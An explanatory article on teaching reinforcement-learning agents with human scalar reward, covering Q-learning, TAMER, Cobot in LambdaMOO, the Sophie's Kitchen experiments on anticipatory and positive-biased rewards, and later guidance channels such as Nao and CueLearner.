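# Learning reward functions from human scalar feedback, and how trainers' strategies distort the signal

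## Teaching a learning agent with rewards from a person

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number, usually produced by a function that a programmer writes, such as one that gives +1 for winning a game and −1 for losing. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person gives the agent feedback while it learns. In the simplest arrangement, this person, the trainer, watches the agent and sends it positive or negative numbers, which researchers call human reward.

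Many people can recognise the behaviour they want from an agent but could not write a reward function for it, so letting them reward the agent themselves is appealing. Early systems passed the trainer's numbers to algorithms built for programmed reward. But trainers also give positive numbers to encourage the agent, to guide it towards something it has not yet done, or because its latest move was bad but better than the one before. An algorithm that treats all these numbers as ordinary reward can learn the wrong behaviour.

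### One training session

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) ran experiments in which people trained a simulated robot. The trainer watches in a web browser as the robot moves around a grid of 30 cells. The robot has to get from a start cell to a goal cell, which takes at least 19 moves. Roughly every 800 milliseconds it tries to move up, down, left or right, and if it hits a wall it stays where it is. Wheel tracks mark the cell it has just left and its eyes point in the direction of its last move, so the trainer can see what it did.

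The trainer has two keys, one that sends +1 and one that sends −1. Knox and Stone told participants that pressing more often made the feedback stronger and that the agent could cope with small delays. They did not tell participants which numbers the keys sent.

If the robot turns away from the goal and the trainer presses the negative key, the agent receives a −1 with a time stamp. The trainer needs a moment to see the move, judge it and press the key, so the robot may have moved again by then. The program therefore has to determine which move the −1 refers to, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Knox and Stone's TAMER, a framework for modelling a trainer's reward, divides each number among the last few moves in shares that add up to 1, using an estimate of how long people take to respond. The program then lowers the reward it predicts for those moves in those cells, so the robot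 is more likely to make a different move when it is next there. The trainer reacts to the new behaviour, and the cycle repeats.

A person could also teach the robot by demonstration, performing the task for it to imitate; by correction, replacing a wrong action with a better one; or by pairwise comparison, picking the better of two stretches of behaviour. Human reward is a form of evaluative feedback, which judges behaviour already performed without showing or naming the right action. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) likewise distinguishes feedback, which conveys how good or bad the agent's behaviour is, from demonstrations.

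A −1 therefore carries little information. It counts against one move and leaves three others open. But Knox and Stone point out that the same two keys work for any task, and that the trainer sees what the agent has learned while still teaching it. They also speculate that giving rewards takes less expertise and mental effort than demonstrating the task. That seems plausible for a task like steering a robot arm, where someone who could not control the joints can still tell a good grasp from a bad one.

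### States, values and the Q-learning update

Reinforcement learning describes such a session with four terms. The state, s, is the agent's current situation, which in the grid is the cell the robot occupies. The action, a, is what the agent does there. The policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions, either one fixed action for each state or a probability for each action. The agent receives a reward, r, which may be zero, after every action.

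What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the agent values future reward. An agent with γ = 0 is a myopic learner, which values only the next reward, while an agent with γ = 1 values a reward a thousand steps away as much as the next one. When γ is between 0 and 1, a reward's weight shrinks with each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the reward ten steps after the next one keeps about 35% of its value.

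A given γ discounts future rewards more per second when time steps are shorter. Knox and Stone mention a system by Pilarski and colleagues that used γ = 0.99 with five-millisecond steps. Although γ was close to 1, a reward one second away kept only about 13% of its value.

Two functions express how good things are for an agent that follows a policy π. The state-value function, V(s), is the return it can expect from state s onwards. The action-value function, Q(s, a), is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows π after that. Their difference is the advantage:

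A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An action's advantage is positive when the action does better than the current policy does on average from that state. If V(s) is 5 and turning left has a Q of 4, turning left has an advantage of −1, even though it leads to plenty of reward.

An agent does not know these values at the start and has to estimate them. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action and corrects it after each step:

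Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · ( r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

The arrow means that the value on the right replaces the old estimate on the left. The new state is s′, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate among the actions a′ available there. So r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) estimates the action's value as the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The bracket contains this estimate minus the old one, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference is added to the old estimate.

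In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz (2006) used this rule with α = 0.3 and γ = 0.75 in Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game in which people teach a virtual cook to bake a cake. Her agent picks an action, favouring those with higher estimates, and carries it out. It then pauses briefly so that the trainer can respond before the update.

If all estimates start at zero under those two settings and the only reward is a +1 from the trainer, the praised action's estimate rises from 0 to 0.3. Later, the agent takes an action that leads to the state where it took the praised action, and the trainer gives no reward. The estimate for this earlier action still rises, to 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.0675, because it leads to a state where praise is available. With γ = 0, it would stay at 0.

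### Tasks that end and tasks that go on

An episodic task ends, for instance when the robot reaches the goal. A new episode then begins from a starting state that does not depend on how the last one finished, and its rewards do not count towards anything the agent did in the last one. A continuing task has no such break, so every reward can count towards all earlier behaviour, as far as discounting allows.

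The same task can be episodic or continuing. Knox and Stone made their grid task continuing by sending the robot from the goal straight back to the start and counting that jump as an ordinary move in the learning algorithm.

Whether a task is continuing or episodic changes what the agent should do. Suppose a trainer gives a reward of +1 at every step. In a continuing task with a discount factor γ below 1, the return is 1/(1 − γ) whatever the agent does, so the rewards favour no behaviour over any other. In an episodic task, the rewards stop when the agent reaches the goal, so longer episodes earn more and an agent that maximises return has reason to avoid the goal.

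### From animal training to Cobot

The idea of teaching a machine this way comes largely from animal training. In shaping, a trainer rewards rough approximations of a behaviour and gradually demands more, until the animal performs the whole behaviour. In clicker training, the trainer sounds a small clicker the moment the animal gets something right, then gives it food. In *Interactive Training for Synthetic Characters*, Yoon, Burke and colleagues (2000) built clicker training into an animated character. In *Integrated Learning for Interactive Synthetic Characters*, Blumberg and colleagues (2002) combined reinforcement learning with insights from animal training. A patent application of the same title describes an animated dog that learns by the clicker technique used on real dogs. Other researchers applied similar methods to robots.

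Thomaz separates these systems from a second group, which gives the trainer direct control of the reward signal. A clicker trainer sends only a positive signal, when the animal or character does what the trainer wants. In the second group, the trainer can send positive or negative feedback at any point.

Cobot belongs to that second tradition, and it worked among far more people than would fit in a laboratory. It was a program that appeared as an ordinary user in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people type to talk and to act out gestures in the rooms of an imaginary mansion. From September 1999, it answered questions there about who talked to whom. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) reports that Cobot's makers at AT&T Labs let it start acting unprompted on 10 May 2000.

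Every few minutes the agent picked one of nine actions. It could stay silent, raise a topic from sport or politics in one of four ways, start either of two versions of a word game called a roll call, remark on the mood of the room, or introduce two users to each other. Anyone present could type a command to reward or punish it. Gestures such as a hug or a spank also counted, but with less weight.

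Cobot assigned credit crudely, attributing all feedback to its most recent unprompted action. It also answered users' questions, so when a user rewarded a good answer, the reward went to whatever Cobot had last done unprompted. Its makers treated such cases as noise. They kept a separate set of learned values for each user and mixed the resulting policies according to who was in the room, because tastes differed and they expected, correctly, that a few people would do much of the training and would otherwise impose their preferences on everyone.

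By 10 October Cobot had taken 63,123 unprompted actions and received feedback on 3,171 of them, about one in twenty, from 254 users. Most of these users showed only a passing interest, with 218 giving feedback 20 times or fewer. For the great majority of users, the policy Cobot learned stayed close to choosing actions at random.

The method did work, though, for a few users with clear tastes. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006), in *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, describe User M, who gave feedback on 594 actions and liked roll calls, which the policy learned for that user chose with probability 0.99. User S, with 69 feedback events, preferred remarks on the mood of the room, and the policy chose these with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 for a random choice. When either user came into the room, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards that user's preferences.

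By the usual measure, the experiment still failed, because average reward should rise as an agent learns, and it fell. Isbell and colleagues suggest that users got bored, so an action they had enjoyed in May could irritate them by August, and that satisfied users stopped sending feedback. The second explanation has decent evidence from Users M and S, who sent less feedback even as Cobot learned what they liked. Two users are a small sample, and nobody can rerun five months of an online community, but the example shows that a falling total of human reward need not mean worse behaviour.

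### Treating a person as part of the environment

The early systems shared the assumption that a person's reward can stand in for the environment's. Cobot's developers had run into this assumption, and Thomaz stated it explicitly and questioned it. Under this assumption, human input is indistinguishable from any other feedback from the environment and concerns only what the agent has already done.

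Building systems this way was practical because existing algorithms needed no change. But a programmed reward function returns a value for every action, so the absence of a reward means zero, whereas a person may get bored and stop giving feedback. In the Q-learning example above, suppose the trainer is content with the praised action and says nothing the next time, and the next state has a value of zero. The estimate drops from 0.3 to 0.21, even though the trainer still likes the action. Thomaz used Sophie's Kitchen to test the other half of the assumption, that feedback refers only to past actions.

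Even a trainer who never tired and judged only past actions could end up with the wrong behaviour, because the task objective differs from the learning objective. The task objective is what the trainer wants done, and the learning objective is the quantity the algorithm maximises, such as the discounted sum of human reward. Knox and Stone stress that the trainer sets the task objective, which the agent never sees, while the agent's designer chooses the learning objective. An agent that does well on the learning objective may therefore still do badly on the task.

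In their example, a trainer wants a robot to come to her, so she rewards every action that brings it closer and withholds reward for the rest, which is a sensible way to teach. If the robot starts five steps away, each step closer earns +1, the episode ends when it arrives, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, then walking straight to her earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66, or about 4.1. Alternately stepping forward and back forever earns 1 + 0 + 0.81 + 0 + 0.66 + …, or about 5.3, so an agent that maximises its return would never arrive.

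She could fix this by punishing the retreats. If each step back earned −1, the shuffle would be worth only about 0.5, and the agent would prefer the direct route. Alternatively, the designer could make the learner myopic by setting γ = 0. It would then compare a reward of 1 for a step forward with 0 for a step back, and take the direct route. But a myopic learner learns only which moves she approved of, not where she wanted it to go, so if something blocks the usual path, she has to teach it the way round move by move.

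## How people used the reward signal in the Sophie's Kitchen experiment

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach Sophie, the virtual cook, to bake a cake, in order to test whether trainers reward only past actions. Many trainers also used rewards to show Sophie what to do next. Most gave far more praise than punishment, even while Sophie was still doing badly, and they changed how they taught as they watched it learn. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had reported such results before.

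### The kitchen and its controls

Sophie stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. Flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray start on the shelf. Sophie can turn left or right to face another location, pick up an object there, put it down, or use it on another object. Sophie can hold only one object at a time. To bake the cake, it has to put the flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, pour the batter into the tray and put the tray in the oven. Thomaz gives an example of a working sequence, which takes 28 actions.

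The kitchen has about 10,000 states, because every combination of Sophie's position, the objects' positions and the contents of the bowl and tray counts as a separate state. In each state, Sophie can choose from two to seven actions. Sophie learned by Q-learning, with α = 0.3 and γ = 0.75. After a disaster, such as putting the eggs in the oven, the program automatically gave a reward of −1 and reset the kitchen. It also gave an automatic positive reward for a finished cake and a penalty of 0.04 in every other state to encourage short sequences.

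Players sent rewards with the mouse. Clicking on the kitchen opened a box, and dragging the mouse up turned the box greener, while dragging it down turned the box redder. Releasing the button sent Sophie a number between −1 and 1. Sophie kept working while the player did this, and if a player sent several rewards during one action, only the last one counted.

A player could also attach a reward to an object by clicking on it. Thomaz and her colleagues expected people to prefer commenting on one part of the scene rather than all of it, and they wanted to see what people would use the option for. The learning algorithm used the reward but ignored the choice of object, which the players did not know. Their instructions said that they could only give Sophie feedback, not tell her what to do, and that clicking on an object was like saying to her, "this is what I'm talking about".

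Players trained Sophie for as long as they liked, usually about half an hour, and then Sophie had to bake the cake alone. The players' pay depended partly on how far Sophie got. Only one player failed to teach the task, but according to the MIT Media Lab's summary, *Sophie's Kitchen*, players' strategies greatly affected how long the teaching took.

### Rewards for things Sophie had not yet done

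Eight of the 18 players aimed fewer than half of their object rewards at the last object Sophie had used, which is where the rewards should have gone if players were judging only past actions. This alone is weak evidence that these eight were thinking ahead, because a player might praise Sophie for adding the flour after Sophie has moved on to the eggs, or might click on an object by accident.

Thomaz and colleagues therefore looked for a situation in which a reward could hardly refer to the past. They counted the rewards that players gave to the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf and Sophie faced the shelf. Both objects start the game empty on the shelf. A reward on a bowl of flour could mean "well done for adding the flour" or "now add the eggs", but Sophie has done nothing useful with an empty bowl on the shelf, so the obvious meaning of a reward on it is "pick this up".

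Fifteen of the 18 players sent anticipatory rewards, which a trainer gives for an expected or wanted action before the agent performs it. For well over half of the players, these made up a substantial share of all the rewards attached to the bowl and tray. Anticipatory rewards are a form of guidance, which means input intended to influence what the agent does next.

Many players confirmed in interviews that they had used object rewards to show Sophie which object to use next, or which to leave alone. Some had tried this and thought it "didn't seem to work". Others said they had never understood what an object reward meant to Sophie.

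The experiment is good evidence that people send anticipatory rewards, but it doesn't reliably show how often they do. Clickable objects encourage trainers to point, and "this is what I'm talking about" could introduce a request as easily as a judgement. Such wording matters because, as *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, notes, the instructions trainers receive can alter the kind of feedback they give. A trainer with only a positive and a negative key cannot point at the bowl, and so might send fewer anticipatory rewards, or might send just as many that nobody could recognise.

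The empty-bowl test is also imperfect. A player who clicked on the bowl may have been praising Sophie for turning to face it. A single stray click was also enough to count someone among the 15, though stray clicks cannot easily explain the players who often gave such rewards.

The interviews were informal and had no set questions, which reduces the risk of leading people towards an answer. But the players had just filled in a questionnaire with an item on whether the robot "understood where I was trying to direct it". That could have given them the idea of directing Sophie, or at least the words for it.

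The sample was also small and unusual, with 18 people from one university campus. They rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, which the researchers considered high. This probably strengthens the result, because people who know how these algorithms work should be less likely to reward an action in advance. A software error interrupted four sessions on the first day, so some analyses cover only the 13 people who completed the task. The count of 15 players is out of all 18.

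### What an anticipatory reward teaches the agent

Suppose that all of Sophie's estimates are 0 and that it has wandered from the shelf to the table with empty hands. It turns left and faces the shelf again, where the bowl sits empty. The trainer clicks on the bowl and sends +1, meaning "pick up the bowl". Sophie's last action was the turn, so the turn receives the credit. Leaving out the 0.04 penalty, which changes the figures only slightly, the update is:

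Q(at the table, turn left) ← 0 + 0.3 × (1 + 0.75 × 0 − 0) = 0.3

The estimate for picking up the bowl remains at 0. Sophie can now turn left, turn right or pick up any of the five objects, and all seven actions have an estimate of 0. Sophie therefore chooses among them at random and picks up the bowl with a probability of one in seven, the same as without the trainer's reward.

The reward can also steer Sophie away from the bowl. Suppose Sophie happens to turn right, back to the table. Turning left from there is worth 0.3, so the estimate for turning right at the shelf rises to 0.0675, as in the earlier Q-learning example. The estimate for picking up the bowl is still 0. An agent that always chose the action with the highest estimate would therefore turn right the next time it faced the shelf, even though the trainer meant the reward to encourage picking up the bowl.

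How much harm this does depends on what Sophie did just before the reward. Turning to the shelf was a sensible move because the bowl was there, so rewarding it did little harm. But if Sophie had just put the bowl back on the shelf, the same +1 would have rewarded the action the trainer wanted it to reverse. Trainers can also undo some of the harm by rewarding Sophie again once it picks up the bowl. These later rewards, and the limited harm from rewarding sensible moves, may help explain how so many players succeeded even though the algorithm misinterpreted their rewards.

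Improving the usual methods of credit assignment would not solve the problem. TAMER, for example, divides a reward among the agent's last few moves, but the agent has not yet picked up the bowl. Researchers had studied delayed rewards, which arrive after the action they refer to, for years, but Thomaz and colleagues considered rewards that might arrive before the action a new problem for reinforcement learning.

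To use the trainer's +1 properly, the program would need to treat it as referring to a future action and identify that action. Clicking on the bowl supplies most of the information needed to tell which action is meant, but Sophie's algorithm discarded it. In a second paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz and Breazeal responded by modifying Sophie to accept guidance as well as rewards.

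### Why most rewards were positive

On average, 69.8% of a player's rewards were positive. Most players already sent more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. This counts against Thomaz and colleagues' initial explanation that Sophie was simply earning more praise as it improved.

They suggest two explanations. Players may have treated Sophie as a social being that needed encouragement, and perhaps felt bad about punishing it. Several players said they thought Sophie would learn better from positive feedback, which fits this explanation. Players may also have given up on punishment because it seemed to do nothing. When a Q-learning agent receives a −1, it lowers an estimate and continues acting, so a person watching may conclude that it ignored the punishment.

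The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the researchers planned further versions of the game that could. In one, Sophie would respond to a negative reward by undoing its last action where possible, for example by putting down an object it had just picked up. If players had stopped punishing Sophie because it did not react, they should punish it more when it visibly reacts. The researchers also planned to let players encourage Sophie in general, separately from giving feedback on the task.

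Two features of the original game could also have raised the share of positive rewards. First, the program punished disasters automatically, as explained in the instructions, so players had less need to punish the worst mistakes themselves. Second, an anticipatory reward for a wanted action is positive even if Sophie has just behaved badly. A player who points at the bowl ten times with a green box sends ten positive rewards without praising anything. The published percentages combine general rewards and object rewards, so some of what looks like encouragement may be guidance.

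Which explanation is right makes no difference to the learning algorithm. If a player sends +0.5 to cheer Sophie up after a wrong move, Q-learning treats it like +0.5 for a correct one and raises the estimate for the wrong move. If the player sends no feedback after a mistake because punishment seems useless, the algorithm misses a correction it could have used. An agent that doesn't visibly react to punishment can therefore lose information even though the update works as intended.

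### How players changed their teaching

The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training. Thomaz and colleagues had expected players to tire, because Cobot's users had sent less feedback as time went on. Players averaged 0.77 rewards per action over the whole session, and by the third quarter many were near or above one.

The researchers think that players sent more feedback once they realised that it worked. The effect of feedback is hard to see at first, because a Q-learning agent explores fairly randomly and its improvement tends to show only when it starts again after a failure. Many players described Sophie as learning in stages, with large improvements all at once, which is how such an agent looks from outside. Some said they eventually concluded that their feedback was helping and then gave more of it.

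That explanation is plausible but rests on what players said afterwards. Players may also have repeated a reward when they saw no reaction to it. Those who gave more than one reward per action must sometimes have sent several during the same action, and the program kept only the last. For those players, part of the rise in feedback never reached the learning algorithm. The timing of the rise was also unhelpful, because reinforcement learning gains more from early rewards than from later ones.

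Players also adjusted which kind of reward they used. Many tried object rewards at first but had stopped using them by the last quarter of training. In interviews, many said these rewards did not seem to be working. They had correctly worked out from Sophie's behaviour alone that clicking on an object did not affect what the agent learned.

Players may also have stopped trying to guide Sophie, but this is less certain. They may have learned that only judgements of past actions had any effect, which would make anticipatory reward partly a beginner's habit that people lose with practice. Or they may have kept sending anticipatory rewards without clicking on an object, which the researchers had no way to recognise. Half an hour with each player is too short to tell. In either case, players changed what their signals meant while the algorithm kept interpreting them in the same way.

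### Whether later studies agree

Surveys still cite the finding, but they add no new evidence for it. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for example, reports that some users intend their feedback to direct an agent in future states. Later experiments broadly support the claim that people try to influence what a learner does next, though few test whether people do so with numerical rewards.

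The closest match comes from work on TAMER, whose algorithm assumes that trainers are judging recent behaviour. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* (2012) reports that in informal tests of TAMER, people told to give feedback sometimes gave it for actions that had not yet occurred. The observation is more credible because it undermines the researchers' own method, but informal tests cannot show how common the habit is.

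Some of TAMER's formal experiments could not have detected trainers rewarding an action before it happened. In *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012), students trained an agent to play Tetris. While the agent was placing one piece, the program credited any reward to the placement of the piece before it. If a trainer saw a piece heading for the right gap and pressed the positive key early, the program would have recorded the press as ordinary praise for the previous placement.

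With a physical robot, it is even harder to infer from a reward's timing which behaviour the trainer meant. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013), in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, used TAMER to teach a wheeled robot called Nexi how to move in relation to an object. They assumed that each reward referred to behaviour between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds earlier. But when Nexi switched to a new action, its movement took a moment to change visibly, so a trainer could reward the old movement after the new action had begun. That reward could then be credited to the new action, which is the reverse of what happens to an anticipatory reward. Knox was the only trainer, so we can't tell from this study what untrained people would do.

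People who can speak to a robot do more than judge it. In *How people talk when teaching a robot*, Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues (2008) recorded people talking freely to a robotic dinosaur as it chose toy buildings to knock down. They divided the speech into direction before an action, guidance while the robot was showing what it intended to do, and feedback afterwards. This supports the findings from Sophie's Kitchen with a physical robot and no clickable objects. But people often use speech to give directions, so the study doesn't show that the same people would use a number for that purpose.

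How people use rewards also seems to depend on what other ways they have to teach. Knox, Glass and colleagues describe an experiment by Kaochar and colleagues in which people taught an agent secretly controlled by a person. Besides giving rewards as feedback, the teachers could demonstrate the task, teach concepts by example and test what the agent had learned. None of them taught by feedback alone. When they used feedback, it nearly always followed another kind of teaching, and 58% of those who used it did so only after testing the agent. Because these teachers could show the agent what to do, they seem to have used feedback mainly to judge the result. If so, Sophie's players may have used rewards to give guidance because they had no other way to give it.

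Several later systems give trainers a separate channel for guidance. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020) lists studies in which people could give reward or guidance to the robots Nao and Leonardo. Such systems may well be easier to teach, but they are poorly suited to studying anticipatory rewards, because trainers can guide the robot without using the reward signal.

The same limitation applies to the study that most directly revisited the original task. In *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2017) rebuilt Sophie's Kitchen and recruited 40 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Trainers could guide Sophie by right-clicking on an object, and could give rewards separately. Only five of the 40 (12.5%) taught Sophie the whole task, whereas all but one of the original players had succeeded.

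Senft and colleagues mainly blame trainers who did not reward correct actions consistently, and they note that the original players had more experience with machine learning. Their algorithm also made the task harder than the original had, because it did not pass value back from later states to earlier ones. The two success rates are therefore not strictly comparable, but the difference is a reason not to assume that most people could teach Sophie as easily as the first 18 players did.

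The same 40 people also used a system in which Sophie indicated each action it was about to take, and the trainer could let it go ahead or choose a different one. Thirty-eight of them preferred this system to giving rewards and guidance. Asked to explain their preference, half of all 40 participants used words about control, such as "command" or "what to do".

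## Giving guidance its own channel

When players clicked on the bowl to show Sophie what to pick up, the program ignored the object and credited the reward to Sophie's last action. Thomaz and Breazeal revised the game so that players gave guidance with the right mouse button, which narrowed Sophie's choice of next action. The left button still sent rewards for what Sophie had just done.

### How the guidance channel works

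In Thomaz's revised algorithm, Sophie begins each loop by pausing for 1.5 seconds. If the player right-clicks on an object during the pause, a yellow square appears around it, and Sophie chooses at random among the actions that involve that object. If the player does not click, Sophie chooses from all the available actions as before. The rest of the loop, including the Q-learning update, is unchanged.

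In the earlier example, Sophie faced the shelf and had a one-in-seven chance of picking up the bowl. A right-click on the bowl makes that action certain, because no other available action involves the bowl. If the player then sends +1, the estimate for picking up the bowl rises from 0 to 0.3. Previously, the estimate for turning to the shelf received that increase.

A right-click does not itself change Sophie's value estimates. Each update uses the action Sophie took, the reward that followed and the best estimate in the next state, and Q-learning can learn from an action however the agent came to choose it. If a player guides Sophie to the wrong object, they can therefore still punish the result. Correct guidance without any reward teaches Sophie little, because the guided action gains value only if it leads to a state that already has value. Sophie might not repeat the action when tested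 without guidance.

*Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* describes a version of TAMER that separates the two kinds of message with four buttons, two for judging what the agent has done and two for judging what it shows it is about to do. The trainer guides the agent by approving or rejecting its intended action instead of pointing at an object. Feigh, Isbell and Thomaz made guidance last longer. A click in Sophie's Kitchen affects one action, whereas their object-focused advice links an object to an action across the object's different states, so a few sentences can cover many situations. They tested it with advice that people gave for a Mario Bros. game.

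### How much guidance helped

Thomaz first tested the channel by training 20 agents herself, ten with guidance and ten without. She used a shortened task that left out stirring, among other things. She gave every agent one reward after each action, and she also pointed the guided agents to the right object at every opportunity. Guidance reduced the average number of actions from 151.5 to 92.6 (39%), failed attempts by 48%, and states visited by 40%.

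One person followed the same reward rule throughout, so differences between trainers cannot explain this result. But it is a best case, because the trainer had designed the algorithm and knew which result she hoped to find.

Thomaz then compared 11 non-experts who had guidance with 17 who did not. With guidance, average actions fell from 816 to 368, attempts from 28.5 to 14.6, and failed attempts from 18.9 to 11.8. Sophie also spent 72.4% of its time in states on a fairly direct route to a finished cake, compared with 60.3% without guidance. A route counted as fairly direct if it was no more than 25% longer than the shortest.

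Players with guidance had fewer failures because they made fewer attempts. On these averages, about 81% of attempts failed with guidance and 66% without. Players decided when to stop, and those with guidance seem to have stopped after far fewer successes. The number of failures before the first success, which fell by 41%, is a better measure because it does not depend on how long a player continued afterwards.

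A more serious problem is that Thomaz recruited the guidance group later instead of assigning players to the two groups at random. The later players may have been more experienced or more motivated. Their instructions also explained guidance instead of mentioning object rewards, and the pause before each action gave them more time to think. These differences could explain part of the improvement. Together with the expert's results, the experiment makes a good case that guidance helps, but the halving of training time is not a reliable estimate of how much it helps ordinary people.

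### Encouragement and undoing mistakes

Players' rewards in the original game were mostly positive, perhaps because people wanted to encourage Sophie. In an early design paper, Thomaz and Breazeal proposed a third channel for encouragement. At first their algorithm treated encouragement as ordinary reward, because they added the channel to find out whether people wanted it.

MacQuarrie (2012), summarising a later article by Thomaz and Breazeal, reports that positive and negative rewards evened out when players could reward Sophie itself separately from the general situation. This supports the idea that some of the original praise was encouragement, but it doesn't show that Sophie learned better. A separate channel can improve learning only if the algorithm keeps encouragement out of the Q-learning update.

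Punishment raised a different problem because Sophie did not visibly react to it. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal proposed in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* (2007) that a negative reward concerns the future as well as the past. While praise means that the learner's action was good, punishment means that the action was bad and often also that the learner should now do something about the result.

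They therefore gave Sophie the undo response they had planned after the first experiment. A reward below −0.25 triggered it. Sophie could reverse turning, picking up and putting down, but not using one object on another, such as adding flour to the bowl.

The negative reward still lowered the estimate for the bad action as usual. In ordinary Q-learning, that lower estimate affects the agent's behavior only when it next reaches the same state, which may take a long time. With the undo response, Sophie goes straight back to that state and can try something else while the player is still watching.

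Thomaz's thesis reports an experiment in which 97 non-experts played online, with or without the undo response. With it, average failures fell from 6.94 to 4.37, and failures before the first success from 6.4 to 3.87. Sophie reached its first success after 165 actions instead of 209. Total actions fell only from 256 to 224, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.095). The evidence that undoing prevents failures is therefore stronger than the evidence that it shortens training.

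These figures are also a reason for caution about the guidance experiment. Online players without the undo response needed 256 actions on average, while players without guidance in the earlier experiment needed 816. That 560-action gap is larger than the 448-action gap between players with and without guidance. The online game may have differed in other ways, but the comparison shows how much results can vary between groups recruited on different occasions, even when neither has extra help.

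MacQuarrie reports that the undo response made players feel that Sophie was not ignoring their punishments. But Thomaz's comparison measured Sophie's learning, so it does not show whether players had originally avoided punishment because it seemed to have no effect.

Undoing an action is also the wrong response to some punishments. If Sophie makes a bad turn and picks up the spoon before the player reacts, it will put down the spoon instead of reversing the turn. A teacher may also say "no" because a task is unfinished, and reversing the last step would then undo useful work. Thomaz and her colleagues programmed a physical robot, Leonardo, to wait when its teacher rejected its attempt at a task. The teacher then led it through the remaining steps, and Leonardo used the completed example to revise its representation of the goal.

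### Guidance on a physical robot

Suay and Chernova (2011), in *Effect of human guidance and state space size on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, tested the guidance channel on Nao, a small humanoid robot. Nao sat at a table and learned to photograph magnetic objects, pick them up and drop each into the correct one of two cups. It had 11 actions to choose from. The teacher watched through a webcam and guided the robot by clicking one of five regions of the picture, three on the table and one at each of the robot's shoulders.

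Each region limited Nao to between two and five actions. The researchers avoided limiting it to one because the teacher would then be demonstrating the task and the robot could not explore.

They tested two versions of the task. In one, Nao classified each object simply as plain or patterned, which gave 360 possible states. In the other, it used four visual measurements, which gave 6,480. The teacher was Suay himself, and he trained the robot three times in each condition. Suay (2016) gives these averages in his thesis:

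| Possible states | Guidance | Actions | Minutes | States visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | No | 135 | 18 | 22 |
| 360 | Yes | 82 | 14 | 11 |
| 6,480 | No | 367 | 55 | 69 |
| 6,480 | Yes | 201 | 31 | 43 |

Suay and Chernova concluded that guidance helps more when there are more states, but their results only partly support this. Guidance cut training time by 22% in the smaller version and 44% in the larger one. The reduction in actions grew only from 39% to 45%, and the reduction in states visited shrank from 48% to 38%. The larger version was also less predictable, because small changes in an object's position could alter the measurements. The study had three sessions per condition and a single expert teacher, so it is weak evidence about the effect of the number of states.

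Suay followed fixed rules for when to give rewards, yet his rewards added up to a positive total with guidance and a negative total without it. Guidance reduced the robot's mistakes, so he had less to punish. The balance of praise and punishment can therefore change with the learner's performance even if the trainer's standards stay the same.

The way the robot chose actions without guidance also affected how long it took to learn. With Thomaz and Breazeal's method, which favours actions with higher estimates, Nao took more than 80 minutes to learn the smaller task in early trials. Suay and Chernova replaced it with a rule that usually picks the action with the highest estimate and occasionally picks one at random. This change saved much more time than the four minutes that guidance saved on the same task.

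### Learning from directions

A trainer can also guide an agent by telling it how to change an action it has just taken or proposed, for example "more to the left". Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020) distinguish informative advice from evaluative advice in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, and a direction is a simple form of informative advice. The trainer can tell the agent which way to improve without knowing the best action.

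*CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) used such directions to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk to a goal without hitting obstacles. For each heading the robot chose, the trainer could answer that the heading was already right, or that the robot should turn more clockwise or more anticlockwise.

CueLearner uses these answers to train a neural network, φ, that predicts a correction for any state s and action a. Its training minimises the average of

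‖φ(s, a) − ε · h‖²

where h is the direction the trainer chose, or zero if the action was already right, and ε sets the size of the correction. In the walking task ε was 20 degrees. If the robot's heading is 70 degrees too far anticlockwise, the answer "clockwise" trains the network to predict a 20-degree turn clockwise.

When the robot later proposes a heading, the program adds the network's predicted correction, then runs the network again on the new heading. It repeats this until the corrections become very small or it reaches a set limit. The 70-degree error might shrink to 50, then 30, then 10. Near the right heading, answers in opposite directions should roughly cancel out, so the predicted corrections become small.

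The trainer gives all these answers about randomly chosen headings before reinforcement learning begins. The robot then learns from a programmed reward of +10 for reaching the goal and −10 for a collision. In every second episode, the program corrects the robot's headings before the robot carries them out. It stops making corrections after a set number of episodes. As in Sophie's Kitchen, guidance changes which actions the agent tries, while the reward determines how the agent values them. But CueLearner's trainer does not have to be present during learning, because the network applies the answers to situations the trainer never saw. An earlier system by Celemin and colleagues also learned from directions, but needed a person to supply each one.

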